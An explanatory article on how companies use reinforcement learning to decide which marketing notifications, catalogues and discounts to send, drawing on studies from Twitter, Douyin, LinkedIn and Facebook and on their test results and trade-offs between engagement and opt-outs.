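# Reinforcement learning for marketing messages and offers: how it works and what it does to users

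## What these systems decide, and where they came from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the outcomes of past decisions to learn which action in each situation will earn the most reward over time. One use is choosing the messages companies send their customers, such as phone notifications, emails and discount codes. The program decides for each customer, often daily, whether to send anything, which message to use and how big a discount to offer. Marketing departments used to make these decisions for whole groups of customers at once, and many still do.

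### Two weeks with one customer

Imagine a woman who orders dinner through a delivery app about once a week, usually on a Friday. On Monday she gets a notification about a new restaurant and ignores it. At noon on Wednesday she gets a 20% discount that runs until Sunday. She opens the app, looks around and closes it. On Friday at seven she orders and uses the discount. In the second week a message arrives every day, and she opens none of them. After Thursday's message, which comes at eight in the evening, she turns notifications off for good. On Friday at seven she orders dinner anyway, at full price.

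Uber (2022) described a real system that schedules notifications for Uber Eats customers. It uses the hour and weekday, the kind of message, the customer's past orders by weekday and mealtime, and her responses to earlier notifications. The system holds the messages that different teams want to send her and assigns some of them to time slots over the coming days, within limits such as two a day. A message counts as a success if she orders within 24 hours of receiving it. This measure would misclassify two of the messages sent to the imaginary customer. The Wednesday discount would count as a failure because she waited 55 hours to use it. Thursday's message would count as a success because she placed her usual Friday order 23 hours later, even though the message made her switch notifications off.

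Researchers use standard terms to describe these systems. The *state* is the information the system has about a customer when it chooses an action, such as the days since her last order, the number of messages she got this week and how many she opened. An *action* is anything the system can do at one step, including waiting. The *reward* is the number the company built the system to maximise, and the system receives it after each step. It may be the profit on the day's orders less the cost of the discount, or a measure of *engagement*, meaning use of the product (opens, clicks, visits, time spent or active days). The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. An *opt-out* is a customer's decision to stop receiving messages, for example by unsubscribing from emails or deleting the app.

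The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen to a customer who starts in state s while the system follows the policy. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. The total, V(s), is the *value* of the state. When the reward is profit or revenue, V(s) is a discounted version of *customer lifetime value*, the total a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2015) sets up the problem this way.

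The higher γ is, the more weight a policy gives to later rewards. *Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of ride coupons at Lyft, sets γ at 0.9 with one decision a week. A dollar that arrives ten weeks later then counts for about 35 cents, and one that arrives a year later for less than half a cent. With γ at 0, only the first reward counts. This gives a *myopic policy*, which maximises the immediate response and ignores later effects.

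Some invented figures show how myopic and long-run policies can part ways. Suppose that a notification tonight raises the chance of an order by two percentage points, and that an order earns $5. The message is worth 10 cents at once, so a myopic policy sends it. Suppose too that it raises the chance of an opt-out by 0.2 percentage points, and that a customer whom the company can still notify is worth $80 more in discounted future profit than one it can't. The expected loss is 16 cents, so a long-run policy waits. In symbols, the system works out for each action

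Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and s′ is the state the customer moves to next, and it takes the action with the highest Q.

### Planning over a sequence

Uber's notification system does not go this far. It plans a schedule, but a model scores each pairing of a message with a time separately, so Tuesday's message has no effect on the predicted response to Wednesday's. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), an account of work at Adobe, reports that most recommendation systems at the time were similarly piecemeal. Many used *bandits*, a simpler learning method that tries several options, tracks the immediate reward from each and shifts towards those with the highest. A bandit treats each visit as if it came from a new person and does not plan how an action changes the states that follow.

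Theocharous and colleagues explain the drawback of this by counting clicks in two ways, per visit and per person. Suppose 100 people visit a site once each and 5 of them click on an offer. That is 5 clicks per 100 visits and 5 per 100 people. Under a different policy, the same 100 people visit four times each and click 12 times in total. The rate per visit has dropped to 3%, but clicks per person have more than doubled. A company that grades its system on clicks per visit will keep the first policy. The number of visits depends on the policy, and a method that takes visits as given cannot optimise that number.

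Earlier messages also change how people respond to later ones. People soon stop paying attention to promotional emails and adverts that come too often, which Theocharous and colleagues call recommendation fatigue. Each message may therefore reduce the effect of the next.

Habits have the opposite effect. Ramachandiran and colleagues compared a long-run coupon policy with a myopic one under the same limit on coupons. The myopic policy favoured riders who had recently gone dormant, because coupons produced the largest immediate gain from them. The long-run policy shifted coupons towards new riders, who might become regulars. The estimated gain in customer lifetime value was 8%, calculated from 16 weeks of held-back records rather than measured in a live trial. Habit is the researchers' interpretation, because their model tracks only how riders move among eight groups, defined by how recently,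 how often and how much each person had spent.

The delay between a message and the response makes it hard to tell which message led to an order. A Friday order may be partly due to Monday's notification, to Wednesday's, or to neither. Catalogue firms had the same problem. Sun (2003), in *Constructing Learning Models from Data*, points out that a customer who is ready to buy will often order from an older catalogue if the newest one hasn't come. In the records that Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006) used for *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, the company could not easily link about 15% of purchases to a particular catalogue. They counted each purchase in the period when it came in, whichever catalogue had prompted it, and included recent mailings in the customer's state. Their calculation values the sequence of mailings as a whole, so nobody has to decide which one led to the order.

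Reinforcement learning takes more data and modelling than a one-step prediction, and it is not always worth it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reserves the method for cases where a firm's current actions alter later states and the rewards come late. A discount that makes customers more willing to wait for the next one is such a case. If customers arrive independently and each decision stands alone, a bandit or an ordinary prediction model is enough.

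### Catalogues, charity letters and email

By Sun's figures, American firms mailed almost 17 billion catalogues in 2000, and printing and mailing made up nearly a quarter of their costs. Firms usually chose recipients by estimating from past records how likely each customer was to order from the next catalogue, then mailing everyone whose probability passed the break-even point. Simester and colleagues called this practice invariably myopic. People had recognised as early as 1960 that a catalogue company might earn more by looking further ahead, but it took decades for anyone to develop a method that a mailing department could use.

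Edwin Pednault, Naoki Abe and Bianca Zadrozny applied reinforcement learning to direct mail in 2002. They used public records from a charity for American veterans with spinal cord injuries or disease, the same data used in a 1998 data-mining contest. According to Li and colleagues, the data cover 95,412 lapsed donors over 23 periods and show what kind of letter each person received and how much they gave in response. The learned policies did better than policies that considered only the immediate return, but Theocharous and colleagues note that the comparison ran on simulators, so it did not affect the letters donors received.

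Simester and colleagues went on to mail real catalogues with a women's clothing company that had records on about 1.73 million customers and 133 mailings over six years. They described each customer by 13 variables, including the time since the last purchase, the average order size and a running total of recent catalogues, and sorted the active customers into 500 states. For each state, they used the records to calculate the average profit in that period and how often customers moved to each of the other states, separately for customers who were mailed a catalogue and those who weren't. From these they computed the policy with the highest discounted profit. Learning a policy from records of past decisions, without trying new actions on anyone during training, is now called *offline reinforcement learning*.

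The share of customers mailed depended heavily on how much weight later profit received. When the researchers discounted later profit at 15% a month, the computed policy mailed 21% of active customers on an average date, compared with 59% under the company's own policy. When they discounted it at 0.87% a month, or about 10% a year, the computed policy mailed 76%. Giving more weight to later profit therefore does not necessarily reduce mailings. Here it increased them because, in the records, catalogues were associated with later purchases as well as immediate ones.

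For the field test, the company randomly selected 60,000 customers who had made a purchase in the previous three years. The researchers divided them into three groups of about 20,000 by estimated value. Within each group, customers were randomly assigned to receive catalogues under the new policy or the company's usual one. This is an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns people to two versions of a system and compares the results. A difference too large to be chance must come from the version. The test ran for six months and 12 mailings, with future profit discounted at 3% a month. The percentages below are the difference between customers under the new policy and those under the usual one.

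| Value of customers at the start | Profit during the test | Estimated future value at the end | Total of both | Total the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −96% | +27% | +7% | +11% |
| Moderate | 0% | +14% | +10% | +5% |
| High | −26% | −15% | −16% | +3% |

The company sent more mail to low-value customers and gave up nearly all of its profit from them for six months. The researchers' model estimated that these customers' future value would make up for the loss, but the researchers did not have data on later purchases, so the +7% is largely a forecast. The moderate group supports the policy better because the company gave up no profit there during the test, though that gain is also a forecast.

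The policy failed with the best customers. It sent them fewer catalogues, and the lost sales outweighed the savings on mailing. The company had previously mailed these customers more than 85% of the time, and almost all of the exceptions fell on nine of 108 mailing dates. The records therefore held very little evidence of what good customers do when no catalogue comes, and the model's confident prediction of a small gain was wrong. Results improved in the last four weeks, when high-value customers under the new policy got 20% fewer catalogues and produced over 2% more gross profit, before mailing costs. The company was keen to adopt the model for its less valuable customers but preferred to leave the best ones on the old policy.

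This test of a learned, long-run policy on real people is more direct evidence than most. But the researchers reported only profits and profit forecasts, not how receiving more or fewer catalogues affected the people on the mailing list.

Email and websites posed a different problem because companies use them to deal with many customers at once. In *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning from Customer Interactions*, Silver, Newnham and colleagues (2013) argued that a system should not have to wait for one customer's history to end before applying what it learned to others. Their method updates its estimates from histories still under way. Like the charity study, theirs tested the method on modelled customers. They used two simulated settings, one for online contact and one for email, both generated from a database of 300,000 customer records.

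### Who uses them in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, Theocharous and colleagues wrote that long-run recommendation systems were in their infancy in industry. Some of the largest platforms have since adopted them. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ByteDance uses to time notifications from Douyin, its video app with over a billion users. LinkedIn has used offline reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, according to *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025). *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) covers a test, on 20 million customers, of a coupon system that takes each person's changing state into account.

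Other large companies still choose each incentive without planning the ones that follow. *Smarter promotions with causal machine learning* (Hu and Xu, 2025) describes how DoorDash estimates a discount's *uplift*, the number of orders it adds to those a customer would have placed anyway, and then spends a fixed budget where it adds the most orders per dollar. Hu and Xu list reinforcement learning and sequential decisions among their plans. Uber sets incentives for its drivers and couriers by a similar combination of prediction and budgeting, which *Beyond Prediction* (Tulasyan and Aggarwal, 2026) describes in detail. A discount that seems closely tailored to its recipient therefore may not have come from reinforcement learning.

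Companies without a research department can buy the software. A customer relationship management team usually handles messages to existing customers, choosing the channel, timing and purpose of each one. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) describes a system that makes these choices for each user, with a marketing professional still involved. It reports that the system increased several target behaviours in a controlled experiment on a multi-service app.

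Vendors sell products of this sort as "AI decisioning". Braze says in *How AI Decisioning Transforms Marketing (A Complete Guide)* (2026) that its product uses reinforcement learning to choose the offer, timing, channel, frequency and creative content for each customer. The client picks the target, such as revenue, retention or customer lifetime value, and sets the permitted actions and limits such as a frequency cap. Braze suggests, for example, using the product to find the smallest incentive that will keep a customer who is about to cancel a subscription. The guide gives no discount factor or planning horizon. Many researchers count bandits as a simple form of reinforcement learning, so a buyer can't tell from that term alone whether such a product plans beyond the next response.

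## Deciding whether and when to send a notification

An app has a message ready for one user and can either send it or wait. If the app sends it, she opens it with probability p, and with probability q it makes her opt out. While the app can still reach her, she is worth V future opens. After an opt-out she is worth none. The two choices then have these values:

Send: p + γ(1 − q)V

Wait: γV

Sending a message is worthwhile when p, the chance that the user opens it, is greater than γqV. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the opt-out risk q is 0.5%, and V, the value of keeping the user opted in, is 20 opens, the threshold is 0.99 × 0.005 × 20, or about 10%. A message with a 6% chance of being opened falls below that threshold, and sending 100 of them would lose the app about four opens overall, including future opens. If γ is 0, the threshold is also 0, so the app sends any message that has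 some chance of being opened.

The threshold rises with V, from 1% for a user worth two future opens to about 30% for one worth 60. A company following the rule is therefore most selective with the people who open the most, and will send almost anything to users it has nearly lost. The threshold is just as sensitive to q, which is hard to measure because opt-outs are rare. A company needs a lot of data to tell a risk of 0.4% from one of 0.6%, yet that difference moves the threshold from 8% to 12%.

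The example holds V fixed, but V depends on what the app sends next. A user who will get many dull messages is worth less to the app, even if she never opts out, because she may stop looking at them. A reinforcement learning system therefore has to learn V and the sending rule together.

A high predicted chance of a click doesn't mean that a notification will make someone more active. Meta (2022) described how Instagram used to filter its daily digest of friends' stories by this prediction. Click rates went up, but a large portion of the digests went to active users, many of whom would have seen the stories anyway. Engineers then dropped each eligible digest with 50% probability and used the results to train a model of how much sending one changed a person's chance of being active. Instagram began sending digests only where the predicted change was large, which cut the volume substantially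 with no decline in engagement. This kind of model, called an uplift model, looks only one step ahead, but it avoids crediting notifications with activity that would have happened anyway, an error that planning ahead does not fix by itself.

### Twitter's streak model

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published by Twitter, now X, gives an unusually complete account of a system that calculates V. It describes a historical policy for recommending tweets by push notification. On a current help page, *Notifications Recommendations*, X outlines five main components of its present system and tells users that it may use their recent engagement to decide when to send fewer recommended notifications.

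Twitter's system periodically went through all its users. For anyone still under a daily limit, it collected candidate tweets, ranked them and picked one. A policy then decided whether to send that tweet. The existing policy was a hand-made rule that sent the tweet if its predicted chance of being opened passed a cut-off. Engineers had set a separate cut-off for each of six types of user through a series of A/B tests. The tests took so much work that the engineers rarely repeated them.

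The new policy added one fact about the user, her current *streak*. If she has opened the last three notifications, her streak is 3. If she ignores the next one, it drops to −1, then to −2 if she ignores another. The researchers split each user's history in half and used the first half to measure her usual open rate. In the second half, they compared the number of opens at each streak with the number expected from users' usual rates. The ratio of actual to expected opens is a factor f. If f is 0.5 at some negative streak, people on that streak opened half as often as they normally did. In every user type, open rates were higher on positive streaks and lower on negative ones.

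That pattern doesn't prove that ignored messages cause people to ignore more. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who opens everything at weekends and nothing on weekdays. Her streaks would predict her behaviour well, even though no message had affected her response to another. The researchers couldn't tell from their records how much of the correlation was causal, because the records came mostly from a policy that sent everything and had no entries for occasions when the system held a message back. They therefore assumed that a fraction κ of the correlation was causal and replaced f with 1 + κ(f − 1). With κ at 0.2, an f of 0.5 becomes 0.9, so the policy plans for a 10% drop in opening instead of a 50% drop. With κ at 0, messages have no effect on later responses and the policy is myopic again. The researchers did not measure κ but tried several values on live users, and they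 planned to collect randomised data so that they would no longer have to guess.

The value of each action then follows from the streak it leads to:

Q(send) = p[1 + γV(s⁺)] + (1 − p)γV(s⁻)

Q(wait) = γV(s)

Here p is the chance of an open after adjusting for the streak, and V(s) is the value of continuing from streak s and taking the better action each time. An open changes the streak to s⁺ and an ignored message changes it to s⁻. Each V depends on the V of the next step, so the calculation starts at a last message far in the future, ignores everything after it, and works backwards. It treats every future message as having average appeal for that type of user, which lets an ordinary computer finish in a few minutes.

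Setting the two values equal gives the lowest p at which sending pays:

p* = γ[V(s) − V(s⁻)] / (1 + γ[V(s⁺) − V(s⁻)])

Suppose that future messages are worth 5 opens at the current streak, 5.1 after an open and 4.9 after an ignored message. With γ at 0.99, the threshold is about 8%. The numerator is the loss from an ignored message. The denominator is larger than 1 because an open also improves the user's response to later messages, which lowers the threshold.

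The researchers stored a table of minimum scores, one for every combination of user type and streak. When a tweet came up, the system only had to look up the minimum. The table resembles the old set of cut-offs, but its minimums depend on what the user did with her last few messages, and engineers can recalculate them from new records without another round of A/B tests.

The model leaves out two things that matter to users: opt-outs and the possibility that attention recovers with time. Without opt-outs, the only harm a message can do is to make a user less likely to open later ones. Waiting leaves the streak unchanged, so only an opened message can restore her attention, even after a month of silence.

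### What 33 days of testing showed

O'Brien and colleagues tested the policies on Twitter users for 33 days, keeping each user on the same policy. Some groups also had a higher daily limit. The figures below are changes relative to the old cut-off rule.

| Policy | Change in daily limit | Messages sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0 | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
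| Send everything | +1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +0.46% |
| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Learned, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4 | 0 | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| Learned, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

The learned policy with κ at 0.2 beat the old rule on all three measures. The other two learned policies cut messages further and lost daily users. They differed from the best one in both κ and the daily limit, so it's unclear from this test which of these caused the difference in results. The share of users with notifications switched on did not change significantly under any policy, but users rarely change this setting, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

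A company that cared only about daily active users would have chosen to send everything. Sending more notifications almost automatically raises that number, because anyone who opens one counts as active that day. Open rate, by contrast, can be raised by sending only the messages most likely to be opened. The researchers preferred the learned policy because it improved on the old rule on every measure, which is a judgement about how to weigh the measures.

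The learned policy does not clearly do better on its own objective either, which was to maximise opens, with later ones discounted. Multiplying messages sent by open rate gives a rough count of total opens. By that count, the best learned policy gained 1.7% on the old rule, while sending everything with two extra messages a day gained 5.6%. The harm from all those ignored messages might have appeared only after the test ended, or the streak model might have exaggerated it, and a 33-day test can't show which. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that an open doesn't show that the message was useful to the person.

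Longer experiments suggest that a month may be too short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. It describes a Facebook test that filtered out less relevant notifications. Users at first spent less time on Facebook than a comparison group, but after a year they spent more. In a Pinterest test of badges, the rise in daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5% over time. These were tests of notifications and app design, not of reinforcement learning.

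Most of the specialists thought complete reversals like Facebook's were rare, and overrepresented in published work because they make interesting reading. Changes in the size of an effect are more common, especially for daily active users. On social media, a change to content ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily active users. If notifications behave similarly, Twitter's test ended when only about half the effect was visible.

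Planning further ahead can also lead to more messages, as it did with catalogues. *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook system that chose among six options for how many promotional notifications to schedule for each person each day. Its motivating example is an inactive user who seems too uninterested to be worth any single message. Several waves of messages might turn that person into a regular user, but only a policy that plans ahead would send the first wave.

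The reward in Facebook's system combined two daily measures and subtracted a small penalty for each message, mainly to save computing resources. When the team tried a reward without the penalty, the system achieved less per message, and they stopped the experiment early to prevent further harm to the results. Their planning horizon was shorter than the phrase "long-term value" suggests. The system made one decision a day, and the team tried discount factors between 0.25 and 0.9. At 0.9, a reward 30 days away counted for 4% as much as an immediate one.

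### Douyin's system sets its own schedule

Twitter's policy decided whether to send a notification, but only at scheduled times. Zhang and colleagues built STEPS, the Douyin system, to choose those times as well. Platforms had usually planned each person's notifications the day before, which ignores what happens that day, or checked every user at fixed intervals, which either wastes computing power or misses good moments. Each time STEPS considers a user, it also decides when to consider them next.

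It does so with *decision transformers*. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, is good at predicting what comes next in a sequence. Here the sequence comes from records of past decisions and contains the user's state, the action the system took and the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward from that point on. During training, the model learns to predict the action from the state and the return-to-go. In live use the future reward is unknown, so the operators enter the reward they want, and the model produces the action that tended to accompany such a reward in the records.

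Suppose the records include many people who had not opened the app since breakfast. On some evenings the system sent them a message at seven, and on others it waited. If more visits followed when it sent one, a request for a high return will produce "send". LinkedIn's notification system uses the same technique, and *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* notes that the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy and can perform badly when the operators ask for an unrealistic return. The method can also credit an action with a result it didn't cause. If someone was about to open the app anyway, the records show a high reward for whatever the system did just before.

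STEPS has three parts, which Zhang and colleagues call agents. The *planning agent* uses the user's state and the desired return to set the wait before the system next considers the user. It works with 100 possible cut-off times, spaced more closely at the short end because an extra 30 minutes matters far more after 10 minutes than after 10 hours. For each cut-off, it estimates the probability that the wait should be longer, then combines these probabilities into a single wait.

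Early versions of the model ignored the desired return (the reward requested from the system), which was a single noisy number among many details about the user. The researchers changed the network to multiply the user information by this number instead of treating it as a separate input. After the change, the system waited about 1.8 times as long before coming back to the user when the desired return was 0 as when it was 1.

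When the chosen time arrives, the request goes to the *filtering agent*. Some events, such as a creator the user follows starting a live stream, trigger a request before the planned time. The filtering agent is a small network trained to imitate the final sending decision without using information about any particular video. It rejects about three-quarters of requests, so the system doesn't have to rank videos for messages it probably wouldn't have sent.

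Requests that pass reach the *execution agent*, which ranks the possible videos and decides whether to send a notification. It depends less on past decisions than a plain decision transformer does, because it also estimates the value of sending and of waiting, using the same kind of recursion as Twitter. Training then gives more weight to the action with the higher estimated value, even if the old system usually did the opposite. In live tests, a version that learned directly from the recorded returns increased activity at first and then lost nearly all of the gain, while the version with the recursion kept improving and then held steady. After the decision, the planning agent sets when the loop starts again.

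The execution agent's estimate of value has two parts:

Q = Q⁺ − λQ⁻

Q⁺ is the estimated chance that the user will become active, and Q⁻ is the estimated chance that they will switch notifications off. The weight λ sets how much a switch-off counts. During training, the researchers drew λ at random between 0 and 1, so Douyin's staff can change it on the live system without retraining.

In STEPS, people choose the penalty for a switch-off by setting its weight, λ, whereas the example at the start of this section calculated the penalty from the future opens that an opt-out would prevent. Zhang and colleagues give one day as an example of the period over which the system adds up rewards. With a period that short, the weeks of contact lost after a switch-off enter the calculation only through λ. The choice of λ can reverse a decision. Suppose a message raises the chance of a visit by 3 percentage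 points and the chance of a switch-off by 0.2 points, and each counts as 1 before weighting. With λ at 1, the highest value used in training, the benefit is 3 and the penalty is 0.2, so the system sends the message. If a switch-off counted as much as 20 visits, the penalty would be 4 and the system would wait.

Zhang and colleagues tested STEPS for 14 days against Douyin's previous system, which planned each day's notifications in advance. Users' active days rose by 0.2843%, and the number of people who switched off notifications fell by 1.9089%. The planning agent contributed most to both results, increasing active days by 0.1808% and reducing switch-offs by 0.9781%.

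These changes are small for any one person. Someone who uses Douyin 20 days a month would gain about one active day every year and a half, and of every 1,000 people who would have switched off notifications, about 981 still did. Other recent gains are similar in size. At Kuaishou, a rival video app, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HGenPush*, raised daily active users by 0.181% with a system that chooses what to send but not when to send it.

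STEPS also changed when notifications arrived and how many each user got. The planning agent cut the share of notifications that came within 20 minutes of the previous one by 36% and lengthened the median gap between notifications by about a quarter. The execution agent's new method of estimating value cut the share of users who got more than 30 notifications in a day by 9.3%. The share who got none also fell by about 4%, so the app notified some people it would otherwise have left alone.

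In the evening, STEPS becomes more likely to notify a normally active user who has not yet opened Douyin that day, because the expected gain is high, and less likely to notify someone who rarely uses the app. This is an efficient use of messages for the company, but it also means that regular users who stay away for a day are more likely to be notified, whatever their reason for staying away. The test did not measure how users felt about this or whether it affected their wellbeing.

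### What a send limit can prevent

Because STEPS has no fixed daily budget, Zhang and colleagues added two hard rules in case the planning agent chose very short gaps. The system can't consider a user again for a fixed period after sending a notification, or for a fixed period after the user opens the app unprompted. Both periods last only minutes, so the rules prevent bursts of messages but would allow dozens over a day.

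A daily limit is stricter, and it holds even when the model is wrong. If a fault made Twitter's model give every tweet a 90% chance of being opened, the learned policy alone would send them all, but a limit of five a day would stop it after the fifth.

Companies often choose the limit itself to maximise engagement, however. Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume* explains how the company moved from one limit for everybody to personal ones. For people who used Twitter often enough to leave useful data, it predicted the effects of each possible limit c over two months and picked the one with the highest score:

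U(c) = expected logins + α × probability that notifications are still on

Suppose that a limit of three notifications would bring 20 logins and leave a 95% chance that the user keeps notifications on, while a limit of six would bring 21 logins and leave a 92% chance. The company would choose the lower limit only if α, the number of logins it considers a reachable user to be worth, were above about 33. If α were 0, it would choose whichever limit produced the most logins. Twitter divided people who rarely opened the app into groups based on their recent behaviour and tested a range of limits on each group.

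Personal limits on notifications raised daily active users by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android phones, with no significant loss of people who could be notified. These gains are as large as those from the learned policies, but they came from prediction and testing without reinforcement learning. A limit can therefore get people to use an app more as well as protect them.

A limit caps the number of messages regardless of their quality. If the system sends whatever comes up first, weak messages in the morning can use up the allowance before something the user wants arrives in the afternoon. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a person who wants many notifications during a breaking event and few on other days, which no fixed limit can satisfy. They therefore raised the limit and left more to the policy. Raising it increased the number of messages sent when the policy was to send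 everything, but with the learned policies the number fell in 10 of 18 combinations of user type and κ.

Without a rule on spacing, a daily limit allows all of a day's notifications to arrive within an hour. For some groups, Twitter set the minimum gap by dividing 24 hours by the limit, so a person with a limit of four got notifications at least six hours apart. Kuaishou's method, described in *TIM* (2024), gives each user a daily quota and distributes all of it among time slots according to the predicted click rate. A penalty grows with the square of the number of notifications in each slot, so the second adds a larger penalty than the first.

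Facebook's 2020 system controlled the total number of notifications sent to all users. For each person, it chose the lowest frequency that would achieve a set share of the possible gain. A controller adjusted that share, for example every ten minutes, to keep the total on target. A person could therefore get fewer notifications because the system was sending too many overall, whether or not she was tired of them.

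Each of these limits covers a single company's messages. Someone with ten apps that each send up to five a day can receive 50 a day without any app breaking its own limit. Phone manufacturers can also impose limits. *Large-Scale Notification Dispatch with Bundle Treatments and Multi-Outcome Uplift Optimization* reports that Kuaishou has to work within per-user quotas set by manufacturers.

Instagram is planning a more gradual limit. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) proposes a penalty that increases as a person receives more notifications, especially similar ones or several in quick succession. A message could still be sent late in a busy day, but it would have to be stronger than one sent in the morning.

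## Learning from past records and testing the result

A send limit contains the damage a bad policy can do, but a company would rather identify a bad policy before it messages anyone. In textbook reinforcement learning, a program starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error, which for notifications would mean sending mistaken messages to real people. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, their paper on LinkedIn's system, that a half-trained policy could send inappropriate or excessive notifications and damage users' trust. Nobody can predict how long training on live users would take, either. LinkedIn therefore trained its policy offline, on records of earlier decisions, and tried it on users only after training.

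### Why old records mislead a learner

Records cover only what happened when the old policy acted. If that policy never messaged people who had been away for a month, a company can't learn from its records how such people respond to a message. The catalogue company almost always sent its best customers a catalogue, so it had few records of what they did without one.

A neural network fills these gaps by producing a value for every action in every state, including actions that were never recorded there. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the resulting errors tend to be overestimates. Suppose that in some state sending and waiting are both worth 5 future visits. The records contain 10,000 waits, so the estimate for waiting is close to 5, but only four sends, so the estimate for sending could easily be 3 or 7. If it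 is 3, the policy waits, which loses no visits, and the predicted value is about 5. If it is 7, the policy sends, and the predicted value is 7. The average prediction over the two cases is about 6 visits, when only 5 are available.

The error then spreads, because the value of a state is used to calculate the value of every action that leads to it. A program that could act on its estimates would send the message, get a worse result than predicted and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't make this correction because it can't send the message.

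In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues built a simulation of an earlier LinkedIn system and trained 128 policies offline on the same simulated records, varying settings such as the size of the network. Only 38 earned more reward than the policy that had produced the records.

### How LinkedIn trained its policy

Some LinkedIn notifications, such as news of a live video, are urgent, while others, such as a colleague's work anniversary, can wait in a queue for hours or days. Yuan and colleagues' system handled only the less urgent ones, while the one Prabhakar and colleagues describe handles both. Each time a notification comes up, the policy determines whether it is sent. If the policy doesn't send an urgent notification, it is lost, but a less urgent one may go back in the queue.

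The engineers first collected a week of data from a small percentage of users. The existing policy made most of the decisions, but with a small probability ε the system chose at random between sending and not sending. If ε were 0.1, the system would follow the existing policy 95% of the time and do the opposite 5% of the time, since half of the random choices would agree with the policy. This randomness supplies the missing examples, such as messages withheld from people who would normally have received them. Twitter's records had none of these, so its researchers had to assume how much of their streak pattern was causal.

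Each record contains the user's state, the action, the reward and the next state. The reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × visits + w₂ × predicted chance of a click − w₃ × (1 if sent, 0 if not)

Only visits before the next decision count, and the click term is 0 if the system sends nothing. LinkedIn used predicted clicks instead of actual ones because a single click is partly luck and it already had a good model for predicting clicks. A prediction has its own errors but varies less from one record to the next. LinkedIn also tried replacing actual visits with predicted ones. In a live test, the policy trained on predicted visits produced 0.35% more visits with 1.44% fewer notifications than the one trained on actual visits.

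The learning method is *Q-learning*. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the value of each action, and starts with random guesses. For each record, the program calculates a target from the reward and the network's own estimate of what comes next:

target = r + γ^Δt × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the two actions available in that state, and Δt is the time until the next decision, which varies because notifications arrive irregularly. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. Over many passes through the records, the Q-values of earlier decisions come to reflect the later rewards they led to.

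Taking the maximum leads to overrating because it favours whichever action the network happens to overestimate. LinkedIn used a remedy called *double Q-learning*, in which the current network picks the better next action and an older copy supplies that action's value. An accidental overestimate in one may not appear in the other. The remedy is only partial because both networks learn from the same records and have the same gaps.

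*Conservative Q-learning*, the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty for valuing an action more highly than the records justify:

penalty = log(e^Q(s, send) + e^Q(s, wait)) − Q(s, recorded action)

The logarithm is always a little above the larger of the two Q values. The penalty is therefore small when the network prefers the action in the record and large when it prefers the other one. Suppose that Q is 3 for sending and 1 for waiting. The logarithm is then about 3.13. A record in which the system sent a message gives a penalty of 0.13, and one in which it waited gives 2.13. Training minimises

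α × average penalty + ½ × average squared gap

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If nearly all the records for a state are waits, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to lower the value of sending. Only strong evidence from the rewards will keep it high.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy will very probably not exceed its true value. The penalty also pulls the learned policy towards whatever the old policy did. "Conservative" refers to the estimates, not the number of messages. If the old policy sent too many messages, the penalty would make the learner slower to stop doing so.

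### The live tests

Prabhakar and colleagues tested Q-learning with and without the penalty against LinkedIn's best existing system, which predicted visits and clicks and sent a notification when a weighted sum of the two passed a threshold. The figures are changes relative to that system.

| Measure | Q-learning without the penalty | Q-learning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
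| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |
| Visits | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |

Without the penalty, the policy sent more messages and fewer people used LinkedIn each week. A learner that overrates sending would be expected to produce this result, but the test doesn't identify the cause. The gains with the penalty look small partly because they are percentages of all visits and users, including people who came without prompting. LinkedIn then extended the conservative policy to everyone.

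The table compares one policy of each kind, and training results vary a good deal by chance. Across repeated training runs, though, the penalised policies did better in estimates from past records and differed less from one another. Yuan and colleagues had already succeeded without the penalty. Their system used double Q-learning with visits as the only reward, and they picked its policy from many candidates. In a one-week test, it raised visits by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. Choosing carefully among candidates can evidently provide some of the penalty's benefit.

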